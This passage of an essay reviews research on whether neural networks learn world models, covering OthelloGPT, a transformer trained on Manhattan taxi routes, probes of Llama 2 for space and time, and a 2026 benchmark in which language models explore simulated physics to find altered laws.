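None of this explains how the network computes the board from the moves. *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* (2024), an interim report, found many separate rules, each tied to a small part of the board. Roughly, if someone plays A4 while B4 and C4 are occupied, one rule raises the network's estimate that B4, C4 and D4 belong to the opponent. This is wrong when B4 or C4 belongs to the player to move. Other rules then have to outweigh it, and the network reaches the right answer only in a later layer.

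Single neurons also detect patterns of discs that make a move legal. Near-perfect detectors in three of the eight layers covered 75 per cent of Othello's 1,036 such patterns, and a looser criterion raised the figure to 91 per cent. Disabling a detector in the middle layers lowered the probability of its move by only 1.5 per cent on average, so the network does not depend heavily on any one of them. The researchers' best guess was that the network relies entirely on a collection of independent heuristics, though they could not rule out that it also uses a single compact algorithm.

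Readers of the report reasonably objected that a conventional program that checks legal moves also performs a long series of local checks when it runs. If a network does all those checks at once, the result will look like a collection of unrelated rules even if one short algorithm generates them all. Another reader pointed out that a transformer cannot use its finished record of earlier boards to compute the current one. The obvious method takes up to 60 sequential steps, and this network has eight layers, so partly reliable rules may be close to the best it can do.

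One could test the first objection by checking whether the rule for A4 reappears, shifted, at other squares. If it does, a short description covers the whole collection. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) uses decision trees to continue the search for such rules.

The finding that the Othello network uses a bag of heuristics concerns how it updates its board. People often cite this as evidence against a world model, but the network still has one if a world model requires only a state. The same finding would be much more damaging to a claim that a network had learned a physical law, because the law is the rule for updating the state. A network that tracked positions and velocities perfectly but updated them with a patchwork of local rules would not have learned gravity.

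### Legal moves or the board?

Vafa and colleagues also applied their inductive bias probe to Othello networks, assigning random labels to boards and using 100 examples for each retraining. To make the test fair, they used only games that began with the same ten moves in different orders.

Training on 20 million games did not improve the transformer's score on either measure. It scored 0.703 for giving the same answer to games that reach the same board, compared with 0.708 for a network that started from random weights. For telling different boards apart, it scored 0.624, compared with 0.843 for the other network.

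The researchers suspected that the networks were grouping boards by their legal next moves, since next-token training rewards nothing else directly. The scores support this. The transformer scored 0.458 at telling apart boards with the same legal moves and 0.625 at telling apart boards with different ones. Four other kinds of network showed the same pattern. When the researchers retrained a network to output the board itself, it often got squares wrong but the set of legal moves right.

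The grouping is real, but it explains little of the poor result. The score for pairs of boards with different legal moves is 0.625, almost identical to the overall score of 0.624, so pairs with the same legal moves must be very rare in this test, at most about one in a hundred.

The same experiments also contain evidence in the network's favour. The researchers retrained it on three simpler questions about the board:

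| Question | Accuracy from random weights | Accuracy after training on games |
|---|---|---|
| Does black or white have more discs? | 75.4% | 95.6% |
| Does black have more discs in the top or the bottom half? | 85.5% | 96.5% |
| Does black have more discs along the edges? | 96.7% | 99.6% |

Training on games must have given the transformer something close to a representation of the board. The difference probably arises because these questions amount to counting squares, which is easy if the activations encode the board square by square. A random label is not a simple function of the squares, so a network that represents the board well could still struggle to learn one from 100 examples. Vafa and colleagues conclude that the networks do not use the board as an inductive bias on new tasks, but that conclusion is too strong given the results in their table.

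### A map of Manhattan

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, trained transformers on taxi rides, each consisting of a starting point, a destination and a list of turns such as N or SW. The best network, trained on random routes, chose a legal turn 99 per cent of the time. But the map that the researchers reconstructed from its routes included streets with physically impossible orientations. Occasional errors did not seem to be the reason, because when the researchers added random errors to correct routes at the same rate, the reconstructed map was much closer to the real one. They concluded that the network was very far from having the true map. Later work found a specific cause for this result.

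Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, found the map inside that same network. For 99.6 per cent of intersections, they could tell from the activations whether the taxi was there, with at least 90 per cent accuracy. In something close to a direct test of the network's step map, they inserted the activation pattern for one intersection, gave the network a move and recorded which intersection's pattern grew most. It was the correct next intersection for 77 per cent of the streets they tested, and the correct one was among the top five for 93 per cent.

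The network uses this map. When the researchers changed the encoded position to an intersection beside the destination, the network output the move that would complete the ride from there. This worked at least once for 99.3 per cent of the intersections they could test, though requiring only one success is a lenient criterion. A separate set of activations encodes the direction of the destination. Without it, the taxi still made legal turns but rarely reached distant places.

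The routes went wrong because the network lost track of the taxi's location. It stores 4,516 intersections in overlapping patterns, with 90 per cent of their variation in 244 dimensions. Training rides began 9 moves from their destination, while rides in the map test typically began 32 moves away. Late in a long ride, with the destination still distant, the signal for the true intersection weakened and the signal for a wrong one could override it. In one common type of failure, removing the competing activity cut the probability the network gave to illegal moves by 80 per cent.

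Neighbouring patterns usually belong to intersections with the same legal turns, which resembles the grouping in Othello. Beckmann and colleagues think this limits the damage when a network confuses two such intersections, because it still makes a legal move.

Their results also complicate the test suggested earlier for orbits, which checks whether a network makes the same predictions after two histories that end in the same state. The 2024 study applied this test to pairs of routes ending at the same intersection, asking whether continuations generated after one route were likely after the other. Beckmann and colleagues examined 146 pairs, 94 of which had failed. In every pair, the activations after both routes encoded the correct intersection. The failures came later, when the continuation took the taxi on a long, unfamiliar ride. A researcher who runs this test on an orbit network should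 therefore compare predictions only one or two steps ahead.

Beckmann and colleagues call the internal map "highly faithful", which is generous when almost a quarter of the streets failed the stricter test. The network also gets lost on long taxi rides, which limits the map's usefulness. Their main proposal is sensible. They want researchers to measure separately how well a network represents its surroundings, tracks its position and chooses where to go, instead of asking whether it has a world model.

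### Place and time in a language model

Gurnee and Tegmark's *Language Models Represent Space and Time* (2023) studied the Llama 2 language models, which have 7 billion to 70 billion parameters. They fed in names such as "Lake of the Ozarks", saved the activations at the last token, and fitted linear probes to predict latitude and longitude, or dates for things like songs and films. The probes recovered a recognisable map of the world. *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition* (2026) revisited the data with a probe that can follow curves, using 17,381 places in the mainland United States and 29,503 works released between 1950 and 2020. It found curved structures for both space and time in the smallest Llama 2 model.

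Unlike the Othello results, these probes are evidence about a large model trained on ordinary text. But they cannot show whether a model computes how anything changes, because a lake's coordinates are fixed, whereas the state of a board or a planet changes by a rule. They also do little to separate the two sides of the dispute. People mention nearby places together, so a model that learned only which words occur together would probably also end up with a rough map.

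One could test whether a model uses the coordinates it encodes by shifting a town's encoded position a thousand kilometres west and asking the model for the town's time zone or nearest large city. The correct answers for the new position can be looked up on a map, so the result would be clear.

### One failure, two explanations

Known rules give each of these experiments a correct answer. Any list of Othello moves leads to exactly one board, so a probe has a definite target. If a researcher changes one disc, the rules determine the new legal moves, so the edit has a definite correct effect. Other researchers can also use the rules to find out why a network failed.

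In the dispute over orbits, Vafa and colleagues took their network's poor force predictions as evidence that the network had no Newtonian world model. Liu and colleagues traced the problem to design choices, mainly the coordinate tokens and the length of the record, and could read the force from networks built differently.

The second reading is better supported for the Manhattan network than for the orbit network. Beckmann and colleagues examined the same network that had failed and repaired some of its errors by editing it. Liu and colleagues trained new networks on an easier problem, with a single fixed solar mass and a single time interval. Their result shows that a transformer can encode the force, but not that their three changes would have fixed the original network.

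Liu and colleagues are at least as strict as Vafa's group about what a world model requires. They consider accurate prediction necessary but not sufficient. They also speculate that only a network that has found the governing mechanism can handle cases radically unlike its training data, though their experiments do not test this.

How much we can learn about language models from these results depends partly on how many tasks a network trains on. *When do Neural Networks Learn World Models?* (Zhang, Chen and Chen, 2025) compares flat solutions, which compute each answer directly from the input, with hierarchical ones, which first recover the hidden variables that generated the input and then compute the answers from them. The paper measures a function's complexity by its degree, roughly the number of input bits it has to combine at once.

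They prove that for a single task, the flat solution is never more complex. With several tasks, the hierarchical solution can reuse the hidden variables, and it becomes the simpler one if

$$\sum_i \text{(degree saved on task } i) > d^2$$

where $d$ is the number of hidden variables, each a single bit. The right side is there because computing the hidden variables has a cost of its own, at most $d$ for each of them. With ten hidden bits, the tasks must together save more than 100.

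An orbit network has more or less one task, while a language model has to continue physics exercises, recipes and court reports with the same weights. If the theorem is a good guide, language models are therefore more likely than orbit networks to recover hidden variables. However, the theorem assumes that training finds the least complex solution and that the input determines the hidden variables exactly. The second assumption holds for a list of Othello moves but not for most text.

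### What text lacks and what it adds

The sentence "the ball rolled off the table" is consistent with many heights, speeds and masses. A probe for the ball's height would therefore have no correct value to predict, and editing the model's representation of that height would have no single correct effect on the next sentence.

Text also describes many worlds, including cartoons, Aristotle's physics and physics exercises without friction. Chawla and colleagues studied a small version of this problem by training transformers on mixtures of Othello and altered games, including one where trapped discs disappear and another where only the outermost trapped discs change colour. A single network learned both games in a mixture almost perfectly. It mostly used a shared representation of the board, since probes fitted to ordinary Othello could edit its board for an altered game nearly as well as probes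 fitted to that game.

Early in a game, the same moves can be legal under two sets of rules but lead to different boards. Chawla and colleagues found a small part of the network, in its middle layers, that determines which rules it applies, and they could switch the network to the other set by editing that part. When the games differed sharply, the network settled on one early. Something similar may happen when a language model reads a few lines of a story and has to continue it under that story's physics. If so, the model could make a wrong prediction because it applied the physics of the wrong world, even if it had learned the right law.

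The biggest difference is that large language models are trained on text that contains the laws themselves, including many copies of the formula $GMm/r^2$, which no orbit network received in training. Current language models can also write programs and reason in writing before they answer. The older experiments on Othello, Manhattan and Llama 2 measured only what a network computes directly.

If a planet on a circular orbit receives a kick, a language model asked to continue the list of its coordinates might extend the old circle. Asked to reason, the same model might recall Newton's law, write a ten-line solver and produce the correct ellipse. The computer does the arithmetic and the formula comes from the training text, but the model has to recognise that the law applies and choose the right starting values. A probe for force in the activations could miss this ability entirely, though it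 is a considerable part of knowing physics. A claim about what a language model has learned should therefore specify how the model reached its answer.

### Language models as law-finders

Vafa and colleagues gave their force test to three language models from 2025, which mostly failed it even with no limit on the length of their reasoning. The prompt described a planet orbiting a sun at the origin but labeled the ten known force values only as "outcomes". Symbolic regression did not recover Newton's law of gravitation from the models' answers.

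The calculation itself is short. In the prompt that the researchers published, the planet is at (−26.06, −7.01) with an outcome of $2.9077 \times 10^{-5}$, and at (−26.04, −7.08) with an outcome of $2.9093 \times 10^{-5}$. Multiplying each outcome by the squared distance from the sun gives 0.02118 and 0.02119. The tiny difference is within the rounding of the coordinates. At the last position, (−20.28, −15.66), the outcome should therefore be about

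$$\frac{0.0212}{20.28^2 + 15.66^2} \approx 3.23 \times 10^{-5}$$

These models could surely state the inverse-square law in words, so the experiment measured whether they would recall it without a hint. The result is weak evidence that they had not learned the law.

Researchers can stop a model from relying on memorised physics by changing the physics. Several benchmarks do this and ask the model to find a law. *Can LLMs Uncover Hidden Physical Laws through Free Exploration?* (2026) instead puts language models in a simulated room with balls and boxes and invites them to explore, without mentioning altered laws. The models can push and throw things and build their own instruments. In 14 scenes one law differs from ordinary physics, and a fifteenth scene has no altered law. A discovery counts only if the model's report gets the law right and the model's own experiments support everything it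 claims.

GPT-6-Astra succeeded in 7 of its 42 runs (16.7 per cent), and the other 11 models never succeeded. The gap arose partly because models had to support the law with evidence as well as identify it. Claude Opus 5 identified the law correctly in 16.7 per cent of its runs, close to GPT-6-Astra's 19 per cent, but none of its reports gave enough evidence. Another language model graded the reports, and GPT-6-Astra reviewed every model's instrument designs, so the comparison may be biased.

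The successful runs include some good experimental reasoning. In one scene, a red and a blue ball changed colour when they collided and changed back when they collided again. Either the balls were swapping colours or each collision was flipping both. GPT-6-Astra then collided two red balls, which should stay red if balls swap colours and turn blue if collisions flip them. They stayed red, which fits swapping.

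Most failures had more to do with a lack of curiosity and persistence than with physics. In another scene, a hidden force pushed the red ball north, and any push or throw paused that force for a while. When the ball started moving by itself, GPT-6-Astra dropped its planned test to find out why, while Gemini 3.7 Flash carried on with its plan after much the same event. Raising the limit from 100 turns to 500 did not help GPT-6-Astra, because it stopped after about 40 either way. Telling it that the laws might be altered and giving it a clue about the scene raised its success rate to 28.6 per cent. Removing the option of building instruments cut the rate to 4.8 per cent.

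The models also reported physical laws that did not exist. In the scene with ordinary physics, the grader rejected 13 of 36 reports for claiming an altered law or giving an unsupported explanation. For instance, DeepSeek Flash concluded that a grey floor tile had less friction because a ball rolled farther on it after an equal push, but the ball was already moving before each push.

Even GPT-6-Astra usually established only part of a law. In one scene, its experiments supported the claim that two red balls attract each other, but didn't show how the attraction changes with distance or whether it also acts on other red balls. The report left both questions open, and they would need answers before the observation about two balls could become a law.
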